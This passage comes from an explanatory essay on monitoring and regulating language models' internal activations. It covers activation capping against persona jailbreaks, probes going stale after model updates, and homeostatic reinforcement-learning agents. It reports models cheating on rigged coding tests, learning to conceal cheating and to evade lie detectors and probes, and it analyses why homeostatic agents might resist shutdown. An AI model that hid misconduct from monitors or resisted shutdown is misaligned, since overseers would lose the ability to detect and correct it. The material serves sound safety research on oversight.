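The change becomes f(m now) − f(m before), and the latest message predicts it poorly because the second term depends on an older message. If the values of f for neighbouring messages have correlation ρ, a linear prediction from the latest value explains (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance in the change. Messages in one conversation tend to be alike, so ρ is likely to be high. With ρ = 0.8, the formula gives 0.10, which matches the figure in the study.

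The reading is therefore closer to a response than to a lasting state, but the second model is too simple because older text matters too. Ding and colleagues' models answered the same question differently after different histories. Older text also has an indirect effect, because the user's messages depend on what the model has already written. An escalating conversation can cause a slow drift over many turns, even if the model stores only the text and what it has computed from it.

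In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a jailbreak cast Qwen as a broker of insider information, and the reading dropped. Several ordinary questions about investing then brought it back to the assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests.

A model playing a role may also be easier to influence. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), simulated user messages changed a role-playing chatbot's behavioural scores more than an assistant's.

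### How activation capping works

Activation capping changes an activation only when its projection on a direction passes a threshold. Lu and colleagues use this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 5.

- If the projection is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) = −3. The rule adds 3v to the activation, and the projection rises to 5.
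- If the projection is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) = 0, and the activation stays as it is.

Ordinary steering by the same amount would have raised both, to 5 and 10. The correction requires v to have length 1. If v had length 2, adding 3v would raise ⟨h, v⟩ by 3 × 2² = 12, from 2 to 14, which is too far. The correction doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to v. The name is slightly misleading, because this "cap" is a floor that stops the model from becoming too unlike the assistant.

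The researchers set τ using 912,000 replies per model, drawn from the work on roles, from a parallel exercise with 240 character traits, and from the default assistant. Most of these replies are therefore some kind of role-play, not ordinary use. The researchers tried setting τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability.

The study's percentiles seem to count down from the assistant end of the axis, though the study never states this. If so, about three quarters of the calibration replies lie below a floor at the 25th percentile. With percentiles counted the usual way, the floor would raise only the least assistant-like quarter of the replies, but two details conflict with that reading. The average default reply lies near the 25th percentile, although the assistant is at the high end of the axis. An appendix also describes a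 cap at the 1st percentile as stricter than one at the 25th, and because the cap is a floor, it is stricter when it is higher.

With the floor at the assistant's average, capping will alter about half of default replies if they vary evenly around that average, though most of those only slightly. This is more intervention than Anthropic's summary of the study suggests when it describes capping as a light touch that intervenes only when activations leave the normal range. It is like warming every patient below 36.8°C, the middle of the usual range. A floor at the average is therefore a narrow target rather than a wide outer limit, the two options discussed earlier.

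Capping one layer did not produce useful effects. The best settings capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and sixteen in Llama (56 to 71 of 80), with a separate axis and threshold for each layer. A single cap may fail because later layers rebuild what it removes, using parts of the activation that it leaves unchanged.

### Results

The main test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Across the three original models, such prompts produced harmful replies 65.3–88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kinds of request without a jailbreak. Capping reduced the number of harmful replies by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by roughly half according to Anthropic's summary.

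Even the larger reduction, 60%, lowers harm rates of 65.3% and 88.5% only to about 26% and 35%, still many times the rate without a jailbreak. The researchers also chose the settings by their scores on the same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well the method works.

Holding activations inside a normal range barely changed scores on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A few settings improved scores slightly.

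The researchers also replayed four worrying conversations with the cap switched on and the user's messages unchanged.

| Conversation | Model | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak assigns the role of insider-trading broker | Qwen | Gives unethical help | Keeps the role, but refuses or suggests ethical alternatives |
| A user believes they are discovering AI sentience while their family worries | Qwen | Encourages the belief | Hedges and suggests healthier behaviour |
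| A user with a traumatic past withdraws from other people | Qwen | Promises to be with them forever | Offers support and encourages contact with others |
| A user who is attached to the model expresses suicidal thoughts | Llama | Endorses leaving the world behind | Recognises serious distress |

These are single examples, and a real user would have responded differently to the capped replies. But they show the method working in conversations where nobody was trying to break the model's safeguards.

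### How far the regulatory claim holds

The researchers intervened on the variable and harm fell, so their results support the regulatory claim for two models and one family of harms. This holds even though the reading correlates only modestly with harm, because a floor can prevent harm in harmful cases even if it also needlessly raises the reading in harmless ones.

But a floor can act only on harm that comes with a low reading. Requests for practical instructions keep the reading high, so a model that explains in its usual helpful manner how to make a bomb may never reach the floor. Coding also keeps the reading fairly high, at least in short sessions, so the floor would probably do little to stop a model from rigging its tests.

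*Assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, a grant proposal on Manifund, reports that in preliminary tests the published caps for Qwen did not reliably stop misconduct in versions of the model trained to misbehave. The applicants give this result little weight because the axis and thresholds came from the original model and may not suit the retrained ones.

Capping can work on rigged tests if engineers choose a different direction. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found one that separates passages where Qwen3.5-27B decides to cheat from passages where it declines to. They then imposed a ceiling:

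h ← h − v · max(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The researchers gave the model programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27% of them without intervention and on 3% or fewer with a cap on its activations. The cap did not significantly change its ability to solve the original tasks. In this experiment, capping a single layer was enough.

Two methods without thresholds matched or beat capping in the same study. Adding written principles against cheating to the prompt worked as well as capping, cutting the cheating rate to 2%, though Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to lose force over long sessions. Adding a fixed amount of a specially trained direction to every reasoning token worked best, with no cheating on these tests. The model also solved 82% of the original tasks, up from 75%. The experiment therefore supports intervening on activations more clearly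 than it supports keeping them within a range.

### Capping and bodily regulation

A cold animal shivers, which generates heat and raises its temperature. Capping instead sets the activation directly to the wanted value and leaves the cause of the low reading in place. The user's messages are still in the conversation, and the layers before the caps process them as they would without capping.

Capping activations is more like mechanically cooling a feverish patient, which lowers the temperature but leaves the infection untreated. If a company switched the cap off partway through a conversation, the next reading would probably be low again.

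It might not fall all the way, however, because the model's earlier replies are also part of its input. A capped reply that suggests calling a friend may change what both the user and the model write next. Capping can therefore affect the cause indirectly, but the replays could test this only in part because they kept the user's side fixed.

Capping also interferes with monitoring. A probe that reads the same direction just after the cap can never give a value below τ, however hard the user is pushing, just as a fever drug makes a thermometer less informative. Engineers can fix this by recording the size of each correction, which in the example above was 3 for the first activation and zero for the second. A running total would measure load, as defined in the section on allostasis.

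### Normal for whom

A fixed range measured under one set of conditions may not suit others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) calculates the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B separately in 31 languages. Its English axis closely matched the published one (cosine 0.964), although it used only 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosines between the English axis and those for the other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili calculations agreed at 0.886, so noise is unlikely to explain much of the difference between Swahili and English.

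On the English axis, Qwen's ordinary assistant state was above the published floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. A company that used the English settings would alter normal replies to most of the world's users, and the corrections would be largest in languages with the least text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not test whether these corrections make replies worse.

The direction itself transferred better. In nine languages other than English, steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to a persona jailbreak from 51% to 23%. Strong steering worked about as well with the English axis as with each language's own axis. A company might use one axis for all languages and set a separate floor for each, but it would then again need to classify the context. Language is at least easy to recognise, though users can switch languages whenever they like.

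Fiction is a harder case because a novelist may want the model to move away from the assistant persona. Requests for a particular voice lower the reading, and most of the role-play used for calibration seems to lie below the floor. The capped Qwen could still play the insider-trading broker, so the cap does not prevent all role-play. But none of the four benchmarks measures whether capping makes a model's villains or poems duller.

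Meek and colleagues found some evidence that such interventions can also change how characters behave in a model's stories. They steered their model along the cheating direction, which was meant to describe the model's own conduct, while it wrote about characters who faced awkward questions. Steering towards cheating made the protagonists lie more often, and steering away made them lie less often, though this effect was smaller.

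There is slightly more evidence on emotional conversations. Capping did not substantially lower scores on the emotional intelligence benchmark, and the capped models still offered comfort to simulated users in distress. Lu and colleagues do not claim that these replies were the best way to respond to someone at risk.

### Changing the text or the training

If the reading is mostly a response to the text, changing the text should also work. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected kind of answer. One insertion restored the assistant's manner in nearly all the models they measured, and they found no sign that the effect wore off over the stretches they tested. Tests with placebo exchanges suggested that much of the effect came from the interruption itself rather than the reminder's content. Inserting an exchange requires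 no access to activations, but nobody has shown that it would help a user in the kind of crisis that Llama mishandled.

Another option is to train the model to drift less. Activation consistency training teaches a model to process a jailbreak prompt much as it would process the plain request inside it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that this reduced the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 62.6% to 0% on Qwen3-8B and from 73.5% to 11.2% on a small Gemma 4 model. Against an attacker trained specifically to defeat the defended model, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was 1%, compared with 94% for the undefended version. Far less harm remained than in the capping study, but the two studies used different models and jailbreaks, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

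Training can shift a model's character. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured traits such as narcissism in Llama 3.1 8B after further training on mathematics problems. Most of the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. Two training methods, one of which penalises the model for departing from its original predictions, kept the shifts close to zero even after a lot of training.

Engineers can also build the limit into training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses the same floor both as a cap while the model runs and as a training penalty on activations that fall below it. The activations are measured along a direction that separates a model describing a behaviour in plain English from one acting it out, and the floor lies midway between the tails of the two sets of readings. The penalty changes how the model responds, as Ashby's second feedback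 loop does for an animal, so a cap may have less to correct. A cap is easier to undo because a company can adjust or remove it without retraining.

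## When a reading stops meaning what it meant

A doctor can use the same temperature limit for every patient, year after year, because a degree Celsius always means the same thing. But a direction in activation space has a meaning only for one set of weights, and companies often change the weights of the models they run.

Suppose that activations have two entries and that a probe reads only the first. Harmless prompts give activations near (2, 10) and harmful ones near (4, 10), and the threshold is 3. An update then turns every activation (x, y) clockwise by an angle θ, so that the frozen probe now gives:

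new reading = x cos θ + y sin θ

| Update | Harmless prompt | Harmful prompt | Effect with the threshold at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | The alarm works |
| Turn of 10° clockwise | 3.7 | 5.7 | It sounds for everything |
| Turn of 10° anticlockwise | 0.2 | 2.2 | It never sounds |
| Turn of 90° clockwise | 10 | 10 | It sounds for everything |

A small turn has a large effect here because the second entry, which both kinds of prompt share, is much bigger than the difference between them. But the update destroys no information. After a turn of 10°, the reading is still about 2 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, so the AUROC hardly changes and a new threshold (4.7 or 1.2) would separate them again. After a turn of 90°, no threshold on this reading can separate them, because the difference has moved to the second entry, where a new probe could detect it.

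If the model's later layers undo the change to its activations before using them, its replies stay exactly the same. Under a definition of safety as "reading below 3", the model's classification would then change even though its behavior had not, which is another problem for the claim that such thresholds can define safety.

### What updates do to frozen probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four probes on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information. The fourth, a refusal probe, was meant to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained the probes on the original models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The other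 seven were forms of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Six layers and five versions of each probe gave 2,520 test cells.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% of cells | None |
| Fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. Across all the updates, the probes for personal information had large drops most often, in 57% of cells, and the refusal probes least often, in 8%. Two of the fine-tuning updates retrained the models' handling of personal information, which may explain some of the difference. But three others retrained safety behaviour, and the refusal probes mostly remained stable after those.

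There is less evidence than the number of cells suggests, because three of the fine-tuning updates were copies of three others with the changes merged into the main weights, and they failed in almost the same cells. The high-stakes probe used synthetic examples written from templates, although the drops after fine-tuning are more common when that probe is left out. Neither model is close in size to those that large companies deploy.

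When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair, label-free realignment, needs no new labels. Engineers run the same prompts through the old and new models and fit a map that turns new activations into old ones, like turning the plane back by 10° in the example. They then apply the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Duan tried this on 216 cells, and it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 that needed repair. That is a lenient test for success, but the probes for harmful requests and personal information returned almost exactly to their original averages.

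### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC can miss the failure in the 10° example, where only the threshold is wrong. Shire and Kim (2026) tested for this failure directly in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze them, and tested them on 18 combinations of dataset and public model update.

When the developer Mistral turned its 7B base model into a chatbot, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The opposite error increased between the first and second versions of that chatbot, as the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. Again, the AUROC barely changed. None of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

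False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first phase of the study, where most updates turned a base model into a chatbot. In the second phase, where most updates started from a chatbot, false alarms doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The second phase is closer to the situation of a company updating a working product. But the two phases also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

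Updates meant to make a model safer can disrupt its alarm the most. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a safety dataset for 25 steps, and the false-alarm rate at the worst layer rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised the rate to at most 1.6 times the target.

Engineers can repair a shifted threshold simply by keeping a set of harmless prompts, running them through the updated model and choosing the threshold again. In the first phase, this brought the false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in every test. Realignment preserved the ranking but was less reliable at restoring the false-alarm rate. One common way of fitting the map left the rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine tests. A company that uses Duan's repair should therefore choose the threshold again afterwards.

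### When training rewards a normal reading

The updates so far disturbed the readings by accident. A company might also use a reading as a training signal, for example by penalising the model whenever its reading for deception is high. Training then favours any change that lowers the reading, including some that do not make the model less deceptive.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers took two chatbots that readily complied with harmful requests and trained them with a penalty on activations that a probe classified as harmful. With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Their activations had crossed to the harmless side of the probe's boundary without much change in what they wrote.

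Refitting the probe after every training step worked much better. Harmful compliance fell substantially, and in a separate experiment a model's honesty score under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes trained afterwards still detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before. The researchers conclude that training on internal readings need not make a model impossible to monitor. But the main test of those new probes used labelled texts from existing datasets, so it is weaker evidence that they would catch misconduct the trained model came up with itself. The improved behaviour was also sometimes odd. One model answered a request for bomb instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other replies were garbled.

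How a company uses the detector also matters. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to label examples for training. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector caught a fixed share t of lies, lying would score 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, and honesty would score higher once t exceeded one third. But a model that tries out its own replies during training can find the kinds of lie the detector tends to miss, which lowers t. Some models trained this way ended up deceiving in more than 85% of replies. Others became honest when the detector was accurate enough or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Training on a fixed set of replies, which leaves less room to explore, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

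The evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg treats such penalties as a form of selection. In the simple mathematical model that Hochberg (2026) sets out in *Fixed or just hidden?*, completing a task earns 1, and the developer withholds the reward when a monitor catches the agent cheating:

open cheating earns 1 − (chance of detection) − (cost of cheating)

concealed cheating earns 1 − (lower chance of detection) − (cost of cheating) − (cost of concealment)

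Suppose the monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, and that cheating and concealing it each reduce the reward by 0.05. Open cheating then earns 0.15 and concealed cheating 0.70. If the agent can solve the task honestly with a reduction of 0.20, honest work earns 0.80 and training favours it. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing and training favours concealed cheating. When an agent that cheats on every impossible task switches from open to concealed cheating, the share of attempts flagged falls from 80% to 20%. Anthropic's researchers studied desperation and cheating on impossible tasks, so a penalty on the desperation reading might fail where a company most needed it.

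Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs, all with a penalty from a deception probe, in which coding models could pass a visible test without passing further hidden ones. The final probe score was low in 119 runs, but in 75 of those the model's pass rate was still over 10 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set. Such a gap does not prove deliberate cheating, but it shows that a low score was poor evidence of working code. The penalty still seems to have helped, since gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 13 of the 90 runs with the strongest version, compared with 21 of 29 separate runs without a penalty. A reading can therefore be useful in training even if it is a bad measure of whether the training worked.

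Anthropic warns of a related risk, that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to hide them. This habit could spread to other kinds of deception, though the warning is a concern and not an experimental finding. A company that trained a model towards "calm" to reduce cheating would still need to count how often it cheated, because a higher calm reading would show only that the training had changed the reading. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) that models have some ability to alter their own activations when asked.

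### Keeping a threshold in working order

A company that relies on a threshold has to check it after every update. The check that takes the least computing power is to count how many stored harmless prompts now cross the threshold. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, across all the layers they tested, this check flagged 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly left 89% of the rest unflagged. It requires enough stored prompts that resemble the company's current traffic.

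Harmless prompts can't show whether the alarm still detects harm. After the 90° turn in the example, engineers could still find a threshold that only 1% of harmless prompts exceeded, but the alarm would catch only about 1% of harmful ones. Engineers need labelled harmful cases to check for this. The old labels remain valid if the probe detects harmful requests, but they may not if it detects the model's own misconduct, because the updated model may behave differently on the same task. Engineers would then have to run the tests again and judge the new results. A company with many probes could start with those most likely to fail. Duan used information available before the update to predict where failures were most likely, and checking the riskiest 30% of cells first caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing which cells to check. Duan warns that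 such predictions can't replace measurement.

The company should also keep at least some readings out of training. It should not use those readings to choose between finished models either, because releasing whichever of ten versions has the lowest reading also selects for low readings. The company then gives up a training signal that might have improved the model. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, and accepts that some misconduct is still rewarded as a result. Hochberg prefers to repair the task so that cheating earns no reward, whether or not anyone detects it. That avoids rewarding concealment, but developers can repair only the flaws they find.

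Some researchers think a complete ban on such training is premature. Neel Nanda argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) that the method could be very helpful for safety and that it would be a mistake not to study it, but is unsure whether using it in the most advanced models would do more good than harm. A company could train on some probes and keep others for monitoring, but Hochberg cites an experiment in which models trained against one probe also evaded some of the held-out probes.

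Developers can also accidentally train on a signal they meant to keep out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude's written reasoning to the system that assigned rewards. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. A similar error could expose a probe's readings, although this one involved text rather than activations.

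The remaining safeguard is to check behaviour without using the probe, for example by running hidden tests on the model's code or examining the files it changed. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If neither raises false alarms and both are equally good at spotting open cheating, then:

difference in flag rates = (difference in detection of concealed cheating) × (share of episodes with concealed cheating)

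Suppose 10% of episodes contain concealed cheating, and the training monitor catches 20% of those while an independent monitor catches 60%. Their flag rates will differ by 4 percentage points. If both monitors miss the same cases, the difference will be zero however much the model cheats. Independent checks therefore need to use different kinds of evidence, which takes more engineering and human review. Even then, serious harms may be too rare to appear in these checks.

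A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI has published a model's reasoning from an evaluation, in which the model tried to work out which answer would earn the best grade. Checks on real use are less prone to this problem, but they find harm only after it has happened. Staged tests can find misconduct earlier, but only the kinds that someone has thought to stage.

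## Agents that regulate their own internal variables

So far, engineers have chosen which internal variable to measure, set a threshold and decided what happens when a model crosses it. Other researchers want to build agents whose goal is to keep some of their internal variables in range, as an animal does when it looks for food or shade. Such an agent would correct its own deviations, so its safety would depend on which variables it regulates and what it will do to regulate them.

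### Reward as a return to the set point

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward over time. Usually a programmer decides what earns a reward, such as points in a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the state of the agent's body instead. Each internal variable has a set point, and the agent's drive is the distance between its present state and the set points. With two variables, h₁ and h₂, and set points h₁* and h₂*, the simplest version uses straight-line distance:

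drive = √((h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)²)

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the variables are water and food, both with a set point of 10. An agent at (7, 6) is 3 short of water and 4 short of food, so its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. Drinking 3 units of water takes it to (10, 6), which lowers its drive to 4 and earns a reward of 1. If it then eats 9 units of food, it overshoots to (10, 15), its drive rises to 5 again, and its reward is −1. It would have done best to stop eating after 4 units.

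Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its total reward also minimises its total deviation, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. Going straight from (10, 6) to (10, 10) earns 4. A detour through (10, 100), which no animal would survive, also earns 4, because the agent loses 86 and then gains 90. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the direct route still earns 4, but the detour earns −86 + 0.9 × 90 = −5.

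The theory also explains how an animal can learn to act before a deviation occurs. In one experiment, researchers gave animals the same cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response because warming up in advance reduced its total deviation. The kind of anticipation that Sterling and Eyer described can therefore arise from learning to stay near a fixed set point.

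In another simulation, an agent began 30 units from its set point, knew nothing about which states were bad, and moved one unit at a time. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units away, because it kept stepping back and learning that moving outward was worse. This safety during learning depends on the small steps. An AI agent that can delete a company's backups with one command may have no chance to step back.

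In these models, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reached its set points could stop acting for good. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. Their agent lives in continuous time and must rest when it is too tired. Its body uses up resources even when it is idle, so every need it meets returns and it has to keep acting. It must learn how its actions affect both its body and its surroundings. It tries to minimise the drive it expects over its remaining lifetime, with later drive discounted, and in simulations it learned behaviour that helped it survive.

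### Proposals for AI systems

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. Lee and colleagues propose an interoceptive AI with three basic features. First, its internal variables follow their own dynamics, and the outside world affects them only through a boundary, as the weather affects body temperature through the skin. Second, these variables are more stable than the surroundings. Third, keeping them in range is the agent's primary source of reward. Most of the variables they name come from animals, such as glucose, oxygen and temperature, but they also cite engineering systems that monitor hardware for fatigue damage. One intended use is in robots that explore space or carry out rescues and must maintain themselves with little human help.

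The *Interoceptive machine framework* has a longer list, which includes mechanical load and strain on a robot's motors. Some of its variables would also suit an agent without a body, such as the size of its prediction errors and the stability of its internal representations. Each variable has a preferred range, and the agent pays a cost for leaving it:

reward = task reward − λ × cost of deviations

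λ sets how much the internal variables matter. The paper suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability, but subtracting a penalty cannot guarantee that by itself. With λ = 1, a task worth 50 and a deviation penalty of 30 leave a reward of 20, so the agent will accept the damage. Designers would have to cap the task reward or make the penalty grow steeply enough to outweigh any task.

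The framework also lets the agent's internal state affect how much it explores. Designers can make the agent more cautious as its condition worsens, or make it explore more, as some animals do when food is scarce. Exploring more might help a stranded robot find a charger, but it would also make the agent least predictable when its condition was poor.

### The case for bounded goals

These two proposals aim mainly at making agents more autonomous and adaptable. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that homeostatic goals would also make them safer. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, contrasts them with the goals of an agent that maximises one quantity without limit. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and sacrifices everything else to make them. Pihlakas suggests giving an agent several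 objectives, each with a target and a weight w:

reward = −Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

In the food and drink example, suppose each has a target of 10 and a weight of 1, and the agent has 20 units to divide between them. If the reward were the sum of the two amounts, 20 units of food and no drink would score 20, the same as 10 of each. Pihlakas's formula gives −200 for the first and 0 for the second. Because it squares each gap from the target, the agent also gains more by reducing the larger gap. Reducing a gap from 10 to 9 raises the reward by 19, while reducing one from 2 to 1 raises it by 3.

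Pihlakas draws three main conclusions. First, the agent rarely gains from extreme behaviour, because too much of anything is penalised and its other objectives suffer. Second, an agent asked for 100 paperclips can make about 100 and then stop. Third, the agent is easier to correct, because it expects its targets to change and so has little reason to make long-term plans around the current ones.

The first conclusion follows from the formula, as long as the agent has this reward and the objectives cover what matters. As Pihlakas acknowledges, the agent must also be able to give up on an objective it cannot achieve, because that objective stays far from its target and the agent would otherwise keep working on it. The second conclusion holds only if the variables stay where the agent leaves them. In an agent like that of Laurencon and colleagues they do not, so it would soon have to act again.

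### Language models as regulators

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep to goals of this kind. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks in text, with 10 trials of 100 steps each. At every step the model received the current values and the reward for its last action, then decided what to do next. In the homeostatic tasks, the reward fell if the model took too much as well as if it took too little. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, describe the results:

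| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | One model took too little and the other too much, though it never used the resource up |
| Keep one variable at its target despite random disturbances | Both models largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent variables at their targets | Both models pushed one variable far too high, and sometimes neglected one |
| Balance two harvests with diminishing returns | Both models often maximised one and ignored the other, but a hint about balance helped |

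In the task with two independent variables, one model began taking more at each step than at the one before. The failures typically came after a period of competent play and well before the text filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). The models usually did not recover.

Pihlakas and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, or fall back on a habit of maximising learned in training. Repetition may also push their activations into a state that resembles stress or boredom. Researchers could test the last idea by checking whether readings of such states change before the behaviour does, which would require access to the model's activations.

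BioBlue gives examples of failures but no overall failure rate, and both models are small and date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current models. They also don't test Pihlakas's proposal, because the models received homeostatic rewards only as text and were not trained on them. The experiment shows that describing a set point to a model and reporting every miss may not be enough to make the model respect it. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) provides small grid-based worlds for testing the same themes, including safety constraints and resource sharing, in agents that learn from rewards.

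### The demand for certainty

Even when a variable has an upper limit, an agent can keep seeking more certainty that the variable will stay below it. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, restates the objective of Ashby's homeostat as maximising the probability of survival over many steps. An agent with that objective prefers a 99.9% chance of survival to 99%, and 99.99% to either. It can always improve its odds a little with more resources, more protection or more control over whatever might disturb it.

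Pihlakas's squared penalty creates a similar incentive. For a variable h with a target h*:

average penalty = (average of h − h*)² + variance of h

If h is 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its average is on the target of 10, but the average penalty is 4. The agent can therefore still gain by making its surroundings more predictable. Keramati and Gutkin count this aversion to risk in favour of their theory because animals share it. Their simulated agent learned to prefer a compartment with steady payoffs over one with riskier payoffs and the same average. However, a powerful AI agent with this aversion could gain by making people more predictable, since they are among the least predictable parts of its surroundings.

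A commenter on Pihlakas's essay raises this objection using the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. Building a fortress around the bin would make the paperclips slightly more certain to stay there. An AI that dislikes effort may not build one itself, but it could cheaply rent a server and run a copy of itself that lacks this dislike, and the copy would build the fortress. Giving the AI other needs wouldn't help either, because it could meet them while the copy worked.

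Pihlakas accepts that this could happen and describes homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent. But Pihlakas argues that making the copy has a downside for the original agent, which is responsible for what the copy does, so damage to any of the original's other objectives counts against it. Building walls also has diminishing returns, and at some point the effort is more useful elsewhere. In addition, whoever ordered the paperclips will probably want to take them away.

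An example with invented numbers shows how far this reply works. Suppose losing the paperclips carries a penalty of 100, the chance of losing them is 1%, and each guard the agent hires halves that chance. The expected penalty starts at 1, and successive guards reduce it by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

| Cost of each guard to the agent's other objectives | Guards the agent hires |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 |
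| 0.001 | 9 |
| 0 | No limit |

Other objectives can therefore stop the agent from building the fortress, as Pihlakas argues, but only if the fortress interferes with them. If the guards block a public road and none of the agent's variables concerns the people who use it, the agent has no reason to keep the road open. The agent also needs fewer resources to post guards as it becomes more capable. Pihlakas concedes that instrumental goals, such as gathering money or insuring against future risks, may have no upper bound, and proposes diminishing returns for these too. Diminishing returns slow the accumulation but don't end it, unless accumulating more requires increasing sacrifices of something else the agent values.

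Designers could also limit how certain the agent tries to be, for example by having it treat any risk below 2% as zero. The agent would then gain nothing from the first guard. Pihlakas recommends something similar for safety checks, since an agent that had to be completely sure it was harmless might use unlimited resources on checking. But the agent must estimate the risk, and if it overestimates, it will start building again.

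### Reasons to resist shutdown

The self-preservation problem is clearest when the regulated variable is the agent's own presence. Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, trained an agent on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must keep flapping and pass between pipes. The agent never saw the score. It received a 1 while it was still in the game and a 0 when it was not, and neither number was defined as good or bad. The agent was designed to avoid surprising readings. Even its first attempts lasted about 19 to 62 steps, so it received far more 1s than 0s, came to expect 1s, and learned to act in ways that kept it receiving them.

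This agent avoided the pipes because it preferred its usual readings, though nobody had told it to value survival. It would have had the same reason to avoid an off switch if the game had included one that it could learn about. Similarly, a robot that treats its battery charge as an essential variable has a reason to avoid a technician who wants to remove the battery.

Whether a homeostatic agent resists shutdown depends on how its designers score being off. In Keramati and Gutkin's scheme, an agent's future rewards add up to at most its current drive. If shutdown simply ends the rewards, an agent at (10, 10) loses nothing, while one at (7, 6) could lose up to 5 in reward. This supports Pihlakas's view that a satisfied agent has little reason to resist. But if shutdown counts as leaving the permitted range, as it does for an agent that maximises its chance of survival, even a satisfied agent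 has a reason to prevent it.

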